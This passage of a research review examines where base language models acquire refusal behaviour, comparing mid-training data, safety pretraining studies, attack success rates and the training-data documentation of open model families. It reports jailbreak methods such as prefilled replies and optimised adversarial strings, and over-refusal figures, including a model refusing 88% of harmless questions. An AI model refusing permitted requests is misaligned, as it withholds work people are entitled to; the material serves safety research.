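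There is also no test of whether the base direction affects the base model's refusals, so the direction may reflect only that the model recognises harmful requests. In that case, the low cosine would be between a direction for recognising harm in one model and a direction for refusing in another.

The evidence counts against the claim that mid-training installed the refusal mechanism that Olmo 3 Instruct uses with its chat template. It is much weaker evidence about whether mid-training taught the base model to refuse in plain text, perhaps through a different direction. Safety data in mid-training could have raised the base checkpoint's refusal rate, and post-training could then have built a largely separate mechanism around the chat template's new markers.

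### The missing measurement

Nobody has published the same cosine for checkpoints from stages 1 and 2, before and during mid-training. Reblitz-Richardson already followed the model's moral representation from step 1,000 of pretraining, so measuring refusal in earlier checkpoints too should be fairly easy. The most useful comparison would again be between the final checkpoints of stages 1 and 2. If the cosine is already about 0.15 at the end of stage 1, the precursor formed before the main instruction data was introduced. If it rises from about 0.07 during stage 2, something in mid-training helped create the precursor.

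The measurement would need prompts that every checkpoint can process. A researcher could write each request in plain text, follow it with a blank line, and record the activations at the end of the request and at the blank line. The researcher should compute the Instruct model's direction from the same prompts and token positions, as well as the usual one from the chat template. At each checkpoint, the researcher should also weaken the direction and count refusals, to find out when the direction begins to affect the model's behaviour and not just its recognition of harm.

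## Experiments that add or withhold instruction and safety data

The most direct way to find out which training data produces refusals is to train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, on data that differs in only one respect, and test both before post-training. Bilibili, a Chinese video company, ran such an experiment on instruction data but did not count refusals. Other researchers have added safety data before post-training and counted harmful answers, but most changed several things at once or started from models whose data is not public.

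### Two decay runs and 7% instruction data

Bilibili ran its experiment while developing Index-1.9B, a 1.9-billion-parameter model. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* of July 2026, it took a checkpoint from before the learning rate began to fall and trained two copies for 50,000 more steps. One copy trained only on natural text, with a raised share of books, papers and encyclopedias, and the other trained on the same mix plus 7% instruction data. If the batch size was the same as in the main run, each copy trained on 200 billion tokens, and the second copy's data included about 14 billion tokens of instructions.

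Bilibili also released two finished base models, separate from the two experimental copies. The standard Index-1.9B was trained on some instruction data, and Index-1.9B-Pure was trained on none. Both went through a decay phase of 400 billion tokens. Bilibili doesn't say how much of the standard model's mix was instruction data.

| Test | Experiment, text only | Experiment, 7% instructions | Released Pure | Released standard |
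|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.75 | 51.21 | 46.24 | 52.53 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.75 | 59.57 | 41.97 | 65.15 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.81 | 28.89 | 12.59 | 28.20 |
| HumanEval (code) | 12.20 | 18.29 | 12.2 | 18.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 63.21 | 57.80 | 62.63 | 80.69 |

In the experiment, adding instruction data more than doubled the mathematics score and improved every other result except HellaSwag, which fell by 5 points. In the released pair, the standard model scored 18 points higher than Pure on HellaSwag, which helps explain why its average over six tests is so much higher (64.92 against 50.61).

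Bilibili doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is the scoring. For HellaSwag and ARC, the researchers scored each model on both the full answer text and the answer letters, and kept the better result. Practice with exam questions might help a model mainly with the letters, so a different kind or amount of instruction data could have had a different effect. The 14-point gap between the released models therefore doesn't measure the effect of 7% instruction data.

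The Index experiment shows that instructions in the decay phase can greatly change how a base model performs before any post-training, even though Liu and colleagues found almost no effect on the loss after fine-tuning. It also isolates the effect of instructions better than Olmo 3's run without them, which also left out thinking traces.

### Measuring refusal in the released Index models

Bilibili reported no refusal rate for any of its base models. But it released Pure, the standard model, and the checkpoint from just before the decay phase, so researchers could measure refusal rates by sending the same requests to all three.

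Comparing the pre-decay checkpoint with Pure would show what a falling learning rate and better text do without instructions, and comparing Pure with the standard model would show what the instruction data adds. Suppose the pre-decay checkpoint refused 5% of harmful requests, Pure 6% and the standard model 25%. The instruction data would then be the likely source of most of the standard model's refusals. If all three refused about 15%, the source would probably be text from the stable phase, perhaps the forum discussions that Bilibili included in large amounts. The standard model might also refuse less than Pure, if examples of helpful answers had made it more willing to comply.

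The comparison could not show whether any increase came from refusals or ordinary instructions in the instruction data, because Bilibili doesn't list its contents. The standard model's greater ability could also affect its refusal rate, as with the later Olmo 3 checkpoints. The tests should cover both Chinese and English, since the corpus has four parts Chinese to five parts English.

### Adding safety data before post-training

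Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch on a corpus they had altered for safety. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A chat model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks of their subject. The team used pages that scored 4 or 5 to build RefuseWeb, a dataset of dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. They also turned these dialogues into moral lessons in the style of web articles and scattered a warning tag through harmful text.

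RefuseWeb would be hard to recognise in a corpus. The researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher, so many of the dialogues look like one person refusing another's request.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, added safety labels to pretraining data instead of refusals. They split educational web pages into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one. They inserted "Safe" after each harmless passage, and "Unsafe", a category such as violence, and the end-of-document token after each harmful one. A model trained this way should learn to check what it has just written and stop if the text is harmful. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text and a control model on the same pages without labels. In a variant, each label also came with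 a short hint about how the passage connects to the next.

*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) started from released base models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The researchers collected about 185,000 prompts, 77% of them safe and 23% unsafe. For each prompt, the base model received a reference answer and wrote a short reference document about the request, then a passage of reasoning and a reply. A larger model filtered the results. The researchers then trained each base model for one pass on the texts it had written, about 200 million tokens in all.

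All three groups measured attack success rates before any post-training.

| Base model | Study | Without added safety data | With added safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, from scratch | Maini and colleagues | 44% | 11% |
| 1.7B, from scratch | Li and colleagues | 9.89% | 2.92% with labels, 1.01% with labels and hints |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Zhao and colleagues | 30.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | Zhao and colleagues | 34.1% | 6.6% |
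| Qwen3 8B | Zhao and colleagues | 25.4% | 4.9% |

The rate fell by about 70% or more in every case, so safety data can clearly make a base model safer before post-training. It is much less clear how much of the drop is due to refusals.

### Low attack success without refusals

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a model refuses harmful requests. The two models trained from scratch without added safety data have the same size and architecture, and both groups tested them on JB-Completions, a set of harmful requests that Maini and colleagues had rewritten as unfinished text. One model gave harmful continuations to 44% of the prompts and the other to 9.89%. The second model had trained on far less text, all of it educational, and may often have written something irrelevant or incoherent rather than refusing.

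The form of these prompts also makes refusal unlikely. A request for a fake passport might become "To make a convincing fake passport, start by". A base model can finish that sentence harmfully, harmlessly or nonsensically, but "I can't help with that" would be an odd way to continue it. The fall from 44% to 11% therefore probably includes many harmless continuations, but Maini and colleagues don't break the figure down. They also changed several parts of the corpus at once, so RefuseWeb's contribution to the fall is unknown.

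In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the safety training contained no refusals for the model to imitate. It most directly taught the model to write "Unsafe" and stop. This is useful safe behaviour, but a count of phrases such as "I'm sorry" would show no increase.

The same researchers show how much the rates of non-refusal and harmful answers can differ in post-trained models. They attacked the control model by adding an optimised string of characters to each request. On one test set, it failed to refuse 90% of the time but gave harmful answers only 21% of the time, so at least 69% of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. On another set, 34% of replies lacked a refusal phrase and 36% were harmful, so some replies must have apologised and then complied. The researchers did not report both measures for their base models.

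A model's lack of knowledge can also lower the rate. Li and colleagues built an artificial world of invented drugs and effects, in which the only forbidden question was how to cause a harmful effect. They trained small models on different versions of this world's facts, taught the models to refuse forbidden questions, and then tried to force an answer by writing its first word. When they removed only the facts stated in the forbidden direction, from effect to drug, the attack worked 31% of the time, because the model could work backwards from the remaining facts. When they removed every mention of a harmful effect, the attack almost never worked. But the model was safer largely because it knew less, as shown by its accuracy on permitted questions, which fell from 73% to 54%.

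Zhao and colleagues used ordinary requests, which a model can refuse. But on five of the seven test sets behind their averages, the judge counted a reply as safe if it refused, changed the subject or was too vague to help. On the other two, the judge sorted replies into answers and refusals. On one of these, SimpleSafetyTests, it classed 8% of the original Qwen3 8B base model's replies as answers, and none of the model's replies after the added training.

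The original base model's apparent 92% refusal rate on these requests is not comparable with refusal rates measured under plain prompts, because every test included a system prompt that described a "helpful and safe AI assistant" and told the model to consider the consequences of its response. Incoherent replies also had to go into one of the two categories, so the 92% may include some replies that were not refusals.

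The models' replies to harmless requests are better evidence that the added training did more than make the models vague. Zhao and colleagues compared these replies with reference answers. The share of comparisons that the 1.7B model won rose from 12% to 59%, while its attack success rate fell from 30.4% to 8.4%. A model that had merely become worse at answering would not have won more comparisons. The original model followed instructions so poorly that it probably failed some harmful requests for that reason. If so, the fall in attack success rate understates how much the training reduced the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests it could answer.

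### How the share of unsafe prompts changes refusal

Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of refusal examples. They trained the Qwen3 4B base model on five mixes of the same total size, changing only the share of unsafe prompts, and tested each version before supervised fine-tuning. They measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with the harmless questions in XSTest.

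| Unsafe prompts in the mix | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.6% | 1.1% | 80.2 |
| 25% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 81.6 |
| 50% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 79.9 |
| 75% | 4.7% | 34.9% | 79.8 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 45.0 |

Before any of this training, the model's average attack success rate on the same three test sets was 42.3%. Training only on safe prompts raised it slightly, to 46.6%, so better reasoning and instruction-following alone did not make the model safer. This fits the earlier evidence that helpful examples can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests.

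A mix with 25% unsafe prompts lowered the rate of harmful answers to 8.5%. Raising the share to 50% did not reduce the rate further but doubled the refusals of harmless questions. The version trained only on unsafe prompts gave no harmful answers, but it also refused 88% of harmless questions and lost nearly half of its ability score. Because it refused so many harmless questions, its lack of harmful answers is weak evidence that it could recognise harm.

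The rise in over-refusal is strong evidence that the unsafe examples taught this model to refuse more readily, because the XSTest judge looked for explicit refusals. Vague answers could explain a lower attack success rate on some of the other tests. At 25%, the model still answered about nine in ten harmless questions, so it had learned to distinguish between requests to a useful degree.

The other two studies provide less evidence about over-refusal. Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects and found no apparent loss of helpfulness from safety pretraining, although their introduction mentions a modest one. Li and colleagues later compared Maini's released model with their own after post-training. They judged Maini's model helpful on 89% of everyday requests, compared with 94% for their control and 96% for their model trained with labels.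 Maini's model refused, for instance, to write a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style. The models also differed in their post-training, so safety pretraining may not have caused these refusals.

### What remains after post-training

Maini and colleagues tested the contribution of refusals separately by adding ingredients to the pretraining corpus one at a time. However, they tested the models only after instruction tuning that included safety data, followed by further training on school mathematics.

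| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after later training |
|---|---|
| Original web data | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harmfulness score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |

The refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points, which shows that refusals in pretraining can leave a model safer after later training weakens its safeguards. Every version had been safety-tuned before this measurement, so the result doesn't show how often the base model refused. In the second row, keeping only the safest pages made the final model more likely to give harmful answers, so a heavily filtered corpus is not a reliable explanation for refusals.

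Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of putting safety labels in pretraining disappeared after ordinary post-training without them. When the researchers wrote the first characters of a harmful reply and let the model continue, it complied 65% of the time, compared with 64% for the control. Using labels in both stages reduced compliance to 7%.

Zhao and colleagues, however, fine-tuned their models on 10,000 general examples with no safety data, and the models kept most of their safety. For Qwen3 4B, the rate rose only from 6.6% to 7.6%. The fine-tuning examples used the same style of reasoning as the mid-training data, which may have helped preserve the behaviour. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the later training did not include the labels.

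When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on data from *Safety Pretraining* and then on general examples, its attack success rate was 17.3%, compared with 13.6% for a version without early safety data. The two versions used different fine-tuning examples, so this is only weak evidence against a lasting benefit from the early data. But the results as a whole show that a base model's behaviour can't simply be inferred from its chat model's. Safety data in mid-training may change a base model's behaviour but have little effect after post-training, or its effect may last if later examples resemble it.

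### What the results imply about released models

These experiments show that safety data added before post-training can produce safe behaviour in a base checkpoint, but not that such data caused the refusals researchers have observed in any released base model. LLaMA 1 refused harmful requests without any text from ChatGPT, so a model can also acquire this behaviour in other ways. Researchers would need a retraining test like the one described for Olmo 3 to attribute a particular model's refusals to safety data.

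The starting models in *Safety Mid-Training* make the inference harder still. Alibaba has not published the data mix for the Qwen3 base models, so their training data may already have included refusals before Zhao and colleagues trained them further. The models could already write refusals when told to, because they wrote the ones in their own added training data. That training may therefore have taught them when to use an ability they already had. Llama 3.2 base models also became safer in the same study, but Meta has not published their data mix either, so they don't resolve the question.

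Maini et al. and Li et al. avoided this problem by training from scratch on public corpora. But even a known corpus may contain chatbot text. The corpus Maini et al. used included Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that a chat model wrote.

The amount of safety data also matters. Zhao and colleagues mixed in no ordinary web text, and 23% of their prompts were unsafe. The estimated share of refusals in Olmo 3's mid-training was far lower, at under 0.04% of the whole mix and at most 5.9% of the Tülu sample. Zhao and colleagues tested nothing between 0% and 25%.

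### A matched pair for refusal examples

The missing experiment would run mid-training twice from the same checkpoint, with mixes that differ only in whether they contain refusal examples, and count refusals before post-training. The experiment that varied the share of unsafe prompts has much of this design, including a fixed amount of data and a test for over-refusal. But it started from a model whose training history is unknown, used very large shares of unsafe prompts, and tested the model with a system prompt about safety. A better version would start from a checkpoint that rarely refuses and whose training corpus is published, such as one from before mid-training.

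Three training runs would separate the effect of instructions from the effect of refusals:

| Run | Mid-training mix |
|---|---|
| Text only | Web pages, books and code |
| Instructions | The same, with a fixed share replaced by harmless requests and helpful answers |
| Instructions and refusals | The same as the instruction run, with a small number of those examples replaced by harmful requests and refusals of equal length |

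The last two runs are the matched pair, so they should use the same document order, learning rates and number of tokens. The text-only run would show whether instructions change refusal by themselves. A researcher could add a run in which neutral factual text about the same subject follows each harmful request. If that model refused as often as the one trained on refusals, exposure to harmful requests alone would explain the effect.

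The refusals should resemble those in real mid-training data, because who wrote them can affect the results. In Bilibili's post-training, refusals written by people made its model refuse too often and forget other abilities, while refusals generated by the model itself avoided both problems. The *Index SLM Technical Report* attributes this to the model assigning low probability to the human wording. A base model might respond differently, so both kinds are worth testing.

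Each finished model should receive plain requests in its training format, without a system prompt. Some requests should be harmful, some harmless but similarly worded, and some harmless but equally difficult. A judge should sort the replies into refusals that object to harm, claims of inability, answers, and other replies. Sampling several replies to each request would avoid the sensitivity of greedy decoding.

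The number of requests determines how small an effect the test can detect. If both models refuse a share $p$ of $n$ requests, random variation alone will usually keep the measured difference within about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a refusal rate of 20%, this is 11 percentage points for 100 requests and 5 points for 500. Earlier tests commonly used 100 requests, so they could have missed a modest effect. The formula treats the two sets of replies as independent and ignores variation between training runs, so the researcher should also repeat each run with the documents in a different order.

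Fine-tuning would be cheaper than mid-training, but it was less effective against attacks on average when Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the same reasoning examples both ways. The average attack success rate was 7.5% after mid-training and 22.8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did better on WildJailbreak, which the researchers left out of that average, with a rate of 3.3% compared with 28.7%. The two methods also differed in how they computed the loss, with mid-training counting every token and fine-tuning only the response.

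A small version would need little compute, since one mid-training run on the 4B model took nine hours on four workstation GPUs. At that scale, a laboratory could repeat the matched pair with refusals at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of documents to find out whether proportions like those estimated for Olmo 3 are large enough to matter.

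## Which model families document their data well enough

Researchers need a starting checkpoint with known training data to run such an experiment or to explain why a released base model refuses requests. Several projects now publish nearly everything they train on, but their models differ a good deal in how useful they are for this question, because some can barely follow a request and others were trained on instruction data from an early stage.

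### What the documentation has to include

To trace refusals to a source, a researcher needs:

- the text from every training stage before the base release, in a form that outsiders can search
- the name of each instruction and safety dataset, with its share of the tokens in each stage
- the format of the instruction data, so that tests can use the same one
- the names of the models that wrote or rewrote any synthetic text
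- the dates of the web crawls
- checkpoints from before and after each stage

The training text matters most, because a dataset's name or category can hide what is in it. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) indexed the full training corpus of each OLMo 2 model to check whether its test passages overlapped with the training data. It used infini-gram, a search tool that finds word sequences of any length. A similar index would let a researcher count phrases such as "I can't help with that" and read the documents that contain them.

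Naming the models that generated the data matters because a chat model's output can contain much of its own fine-tuning data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, had a post-trained OLMo 2 model write about 930,000 examples and used them to fine-tune the OLMo 2 7B base model. The resulting model scored 78% on GSM8K, compared with 74% for the official fine-tuned version, but did worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%). A new model could learn refusals in the same way.

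### How the families compare

The table includes a few projects not mentioned earlier. LLM360 releases models with their data, training logs and checkpoints. Marin is an open project that publishes its training decisions, including the mistakes. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute built the Deep Ignorance models to study filtering out dangerous knowledge. SmolLM3 comes from Hugging Face, which hosts most open models.

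| Model family | What outsiders can examine | Instruction or safety data before the base release | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Full corpus and checkpoints | No separate dataset | Weak at following requests |
| Amber 7B (LLM360) | Full corpus and checkpoints | No separate dataset | Weak at following requests |
| K2 65B (LLM360) | Data in training order, matched to checkpoints | Outsiders can search the published sequence | Expensive to retrain |
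| K2-Horizon (LLM360) | Pretraining data, and code to regenerate mid-training data | Instruction set of 159 GB in pretraining | Regenerated text will differ from the original |
| OLMo 2 | Data for every stage, and checkpoints | Flan, forum answers and mathematics problems | Base models are averages of several runs |
| Olmo 3 | Data for every stage, and checkpoints | Flan, quizzes, thinking traces and a Tülu 3 sample | No count of safety examples |
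| Marin 8B | Datasets and shares for every phase | Flan, at 3.0% of the last cooldown | Rewritten web text in the later phases |
| Deep Ignorance 6.9B | Both data mixes, and checkpoints for most models | Flan (16.9%) and Stack Exchange (2.8%) in annealing | Short training run |
| SmolLM3 3B | Datasets and shares for every stage, and checkpoints | Instruction and reasoning data in the last stage | No count of refusals |
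| Nemotron 3 Nano | Many of the datasets, and shares by category | Large amounts in both phases | NVIDIA filtered some of the data again before publishing it |
| Soofi S | Shares by source, with about 99% of the data obtainable | Large amounts, including a safety dataset | Instruction data from the first phase on |
| Index-1.9B | Rough proportions, and three useful checkpoints | None in Pure, an unstated share in the standard model | Unpublished corpus |
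| Qwen, Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek, Kimi | Weights and partial descriptions | Only general descriptions, if any | Nobody outside can search the data |

The developers in the last row have all released base checkpoints for at least some of their models. Outsiders can measure how often those checkpoints refuse but can't look up why.

Droste and colleagues apply the label "fully open", which means that people can inspect the data, to Soofi S, Olmo 3 and Apertus, a Swiss family with 8B and 70B versions. Two of these three families almost certainly trained on refusals before the base release, so the label doesn't show that a base model is free of refusal training.

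### Pythia and the LLM360 models

Pythia comes closest to a baseline from before modern chatbots. EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, a public corpus released nearly two years before ChatGPT. According to Shi and colleagues, Pythia is open only about pretraining, but the models have no mid-training stage to document. The corpus does contain some canned replies from older bots, in its chat logs from Ubuntu support channels.

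Pythia is a weak model. The 12B version refused 13% of harmful requests under a plain prompt and often wrote nonsense. It may have failed to recognise many of the prompts as requests, so its low refusal rate is weaker evidence that ordinary text teaches little refusal than the same rate in a stronger model would be.

Amber is also well documented but performs poorly. The *Index SLM Technical Report* lists it among the few models whose developers disclosed both the full corpus and the training process. But in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on OLMo 2, Amber 7B scored 24.7 on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25, and 4.8 on GSM8K. OLMo 2 7B scored 63.7 on MMLU and 67.5 on GSM8K.

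The documentation for LLM360's larger model, the 65-billion-parameter K2, is unusually helpful. The project published the exact sequence of training data and matched each chunk to a checkpoint (*LLM360 K2*, 2025). If the refusal rate rose from 5% to 20% between two neighbouring checkpoints, a researcher could look for refusals in the data the model trained on in between. They could then test whether those refusals caused the increase by resuming training from the earlier checkpoint without them.

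The newest model in the line is harder to trace. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) lists about 21.6 terabytes of training data in five collections. One collection holds 159 gigabytes of instruction-following data in the style of supervised fine-tuning. That is only 0.7% of the total by size, but the mathematics collection also contains dialogues and the web collection contains question-answering text. Training on these collections exposes a base model to instructions before mid-training begins.

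LLM360 released the pipelines that generate K2-Horizon's mid-training data. A pipeline that samples from a language model would not reproduce the original text exactly if run again, and a different version of that model might refuse more or less often. A researcher could use the pipelines to estimate how many refusals they tend to produce, but would need the original output to count the refusals K2-Horizon trained on.

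### OLMo 2: instructions without a named safety dataset

OLMo 2 is useful because its mid-training data has plenty of instructions but no dataset described as safety data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists seven sources for the first stage, none of them an instruction dataset. They supplied 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. Mid-training then added selected questions and answers from Stack Exchange, about 10.7 billion tokens of mostly synthetic mathematics, and Flan.

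The developers trained the models on samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens drawn from a pool of high-quality text. Flan's 17 billion tokens are about 2% of the pool, but the samples have a different composition, so the share of Flan the models saw is the one given in the report's separate breakdown of each sample. In the Deep Ignorance models, whose annealing mix has a similar structure, Flan made up nearly 17% of the tokens.

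Olmo 3 also used Flan but added the Tülu 3 sample, which probably contains tens of thousands of refusals. If OLMo 2's base models rarely refused and Olmo 3's often did, the Tülu sample would be a plausible cause. The comparison couldn't establish this, though, because the two generations also differ in web data, thinking traces and ability.

Labunets found little refusal in the OLMo 2 1B base model, though the doubts about how Labunets prompted it still apply. If that model had the same kind of mid-training mix as the larger OLMo 2 models, a substantial amount of Flan was not enough to make it refuse often.

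Each released OLMo 2 model averages the weights from several mid-training runs. For the 7B model, the developers ran mid-training three times on 50 billion tokens, in a different random order each time. For the 13B and 32B models, they averaged three runs on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion. Researchers can still tell which datasets the models trained on, but an averaged checkpoint doesn't correspond to one sequence of data. A researcher would have to follow a single run to find when refusals appeared during mid-training.

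### The Deep Ignorance models and the effect of filtering

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of annealing data. Both data mixes are public, and the releases include models from the end of each phase, so a researcher can measure what annealing changed.

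The annealing mix is half web text. Flan supplies 8.4 billion tokens and Stack Exchange 1.4 billion, and most of the rest comes from academic papers and Wikipedia. O'Brien and colleagues included the instruction-like data to familiarize the models with the format of the tests. They did no instruction fine-tuning. They list 60,000 documents from the Camel datasets as academic knowledge, although these are science problems with solutions written by a chat model.

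These models are particularly valuable because they come in filtered and unfiltered versions. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two of about 6,000 terms related to dangerous biology, which was 8.4% of documents in pretraining and 9.4% in annealing. The baseline model trained on the unfiltered data for the same number of tokens.

This control is needed to test whether filtering raises the refusal rate. A researcher could send both models harmful requests about biology and about unrelated subjects such as fraud. If the filter made refusals relatively more common in text about biology, the filtered model should refuse more of the biology requests than the unfiltered model does, and about the same share of the others. If the filter only removed knowledge, the filtered model should give wrong or vague answers more often without refusing more often.

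The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU, well above guessing but far below OLMo 2 7B, so it may misunderstand some requests. But it is cheap to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues put a complete run at about 15,600 GPU-hours. Annealing uses an eleventh of the tokens, so repeating it without Flan would take roughly 1,400 GPU-hours, or $2,800 at the $2 an hour that Olmo 3's developers assumed.

### Marin's two cooldowns

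Marin reports the data it used in each phase of training its 8B model. It trained the model on about 12.7 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate twice, a step it calls a cooldown. It had planned to adapt the recipe during training.

| Phase | Tokens so far at the end | Main data | Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 3.78 trillion | Web text, code and mathematics | No |
| First cooldown | 4.78 trillion | Selected web text, papers, mathematics and Stack Exchange | No |
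| High learning rate again | 11.1 trillion | Nemotron-CC web data and code | No |
| Second cooldown | 12.75 trillion | Nemotron-CC, papers, code, mathematics and forum answers | 3.0% |

The team left Flan out of the first cooldown because they were suspicious of its repetitive templates. The resulting checkpoint had been through a full cooldown without a dedicated instruction dataset, but it was still fairly capable, scoring 65.3 on MMLU and 50.9 on GSM8K. This makes it one of the best places to look for refusals learned from other text. It scored only 9.2% on a test of following precise instructions, so the harmful requests used to test for refusals would need simple wording.

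The second cooldown used about 40 billion tokens of Flan. Comparing refusal rates before and after each cooldown would help separate the effect of the falling learning rate from the effect of new data. But the second cooldown also added synthetic data, Nemotron-CC pages that a chat model had rewritten, which made up about 22% of the mix. A rise in refusals after that cooldown could have come from Flan or from the rewritten pages.

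Marin also ran short experiments to choose its cooldown data. The mix that scored best on benchmarks was 70% ordinary pretraining text, 15% Flan and 15% text from a high-quality source. A mix with 30% Flan and no such source scored worse than ordinary pretraining text alone. These results explain why developers keep including Flan in the training data for base models. A moderate amount restores the practice with questions that papers and encyclopedias don't provide.

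Two side branches could be even more informative. Both continued to lower the learning rate to try to make the model easier to fine-tune. One, Raccoon, started from the first cooldown. The other, Spoonbill, added 1% Flan and 0.3% Tülu 3 data. If the Tülu data included its safety examples in the usual proportion, they made up about 0.035% of Spoonbill's mix, which is close to the high estimate for refusals in Olmo 3. A difference in refusal between the branches would hint at the effect of so little safety data, though the branches also differed in their final learning rate and in a setting that stabilised training.

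Neither branch led to the released model, so someone who read that Marin had used Tülu data in a cooldown might mistakenly look for its effects in the released weights.

### Borrowed data in Soofi S, and a missing corpus at Index

A detailed list of training data helps only if the reader traces each source to its origin. Droste and colleagues list the small safety dataset in Soofi S's annealing pool, and also 18.4 billion tokens of instruction data from the Dolmino pool that Ettinger and colleagues assembled for Olmo 3. That pool's instruction data consists of Flan and the reformatted Tülu set, so Soofi S probably trained on Tülu's refusals as well.

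The choice of checkpoint matters for Soofi S too. The developers evaluated a base checkpoint from the end of annealing. They then trained the model to handle long documents, using another 100 billion tokens from a pool that was about 73% supervised fine-tuning data. A long-context version would therefore have trained on tens of billions more instruction tokens than the version in the main evaluations.

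Outsiders can obtain every component except a licensed newspaper archive, which makes up 1.3% of the first phase. Droste and colleagues point out that this satisfies the Open Source AI Definition, which lets developers describe data they aren't allowed to share, but would not meet stricter European proposals. The gap is minor for tracing refusals, because the instruction datasets are all obtainable and newspapers are unlikely to contain many examples of an assistant turning down a request.

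Index-1.9B has the opposite problem. Its three released checkpoints suit an experiment very well, but outsiders can't check whether the filter for the Pure model worked or search the standard model's instruction data for refusals.

Hugging Face disclosed more about SmolLM3, publishing the datasets used in each stage of pretraining and the weight given to each dataset. The last pretraining stage includes instruction and reasoning data. As with Poolside's models, a further stage of training comes only after the base checkpoint. For SmolLM3, that stage uses reasoning examples.

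### Which checkpoints can support which claim

The statement that a model refuses "before safety tuning" has three meanings, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | Suitable checkpoints | What a researcher still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses before its developer's post-training | Any released base model, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma | Which stages the developer counts as post-training |
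| The model refuses without having seen examples written to teach refusal | Pythia; OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 at the end of their first stage; Marin at 4.78 trillion tokens; the Deep Ignorance models before annealing | Whether a search of the corpus finds any such examples |
| The model refuses without having seen text from a chatbot | Pythia | Whether text from older bots matters |

For the second claim, OLMo 2's released base models and the annealed Deep Ignorance models are also candidates if a search of Flan and the smaller datasets finds no refusals written for training. They would have an advantage, because a model trained on answering questions is more likely to interpret a harmful request correctly. Olmo 3's released base model and Soofi S are poor candidates because their training data probably includes such refusals.

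The third claim is much harder to support. OLMo 2, Marin and the Deep Ignorance models all used web text from the DCLM collection, and *Who Put the I in AI?* found chatbot transcripts in the corpus of an OLMo 2 model. LLaMA 1's dates are early enough, but Meta did not publish the corpus, so outsiders cannot search the version it trained on. Pythia is the only family in the comparison with both early dates and a public corpus.

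Pythia can support the third claim only in one direction. If it refuses harmful requests clearly more often than equally difficult harmless ones, then refusal does not require modern chatbot text. If Pythia shows no clear difference, the cause may be its limited ability. Training a modern 7B model on text from before November 2022 and publishing the corpus would be a stronger test, but it would cost far more than repeating a mid-training run.

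### What a base model's behaviour reveals about an undisclosed mix

For most popular open-weight models, outsiders have only the weights as evidence of what the training data contained. A model that responds correctly to a chat template was not necessarily trained on instruction data, because a capable model can work out the format from words such as "user" and "assistant".

A better test would remove that clue by giving the base model only the marker that opens a user's turn and letting it continue. A model that has trained on the template should write a plausible question, close the user's turn and begin the assistant's. A researcher could then repeat the test, replacing the special markers with unused tokens but keeping the readable words. If the model produces the conversation only with the real markers, it almost certainly learned them in training.

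Barbero and colleagues used a similar method on post-trained models. They gave OLMo 2 13B the opening of its chat template, let it continue, and searched its fine-tuning data for the closest match in meaning. Some of the output was nearly identical to real training examples. In one case the model reproduced a question about powers of 12 and 6 with the same answer and working, and changed only the incorrect answer choices. Comparing the texts character by character would have missed that match, and they estimate that such comparisons find at most a tenth of the training data that can be extracted from a model.

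Their reasoning assumes that the template appears only in post-training and therefore steers the model towards post-training data. Success with a base model would instead suggest that the developer had used the template earlier. Failure would be less informative, because a base model can train on conversations without chat markers, as Olmo 3's did with Tülu's.

The similarity scores also need a baseline. Output generated from the template had an average score of 0.892 against the closest fine-tuning example, while output generated from only an end-of-document token averaged 0.857. Most text written by a model like this resembles something in a collection of 939,000 examples, so a high score alone proves little. For a model such as Qwen, a researcher would also have to guess which datasets to compare the output with.

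It would be simpler to let a base model write documents from nothing and count the refusals. If refusals are a share $p$ of the documents it writes, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Refusals make up an estimated 0.009% to 0.036% of documents in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. If the model generated documents in the same proportions, a researcher would need between 8,000 and 33,000 samples for about a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. This is feasible, since Barbero and colleagues generated a million. But the samples would not show whether a refusal came from a safety dataset or from a conversation somebody posted online.

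### How reliable membership tests are

A membership test estimates whether a model was trained on a particular document. Most of these tests work because models predict text better if they were trained on it. One of the simplest, called Zlib, compares the model's loss on a document with the document's compressed size. This corrects for repetitive text, which is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it.

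Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such a test by its AUC:

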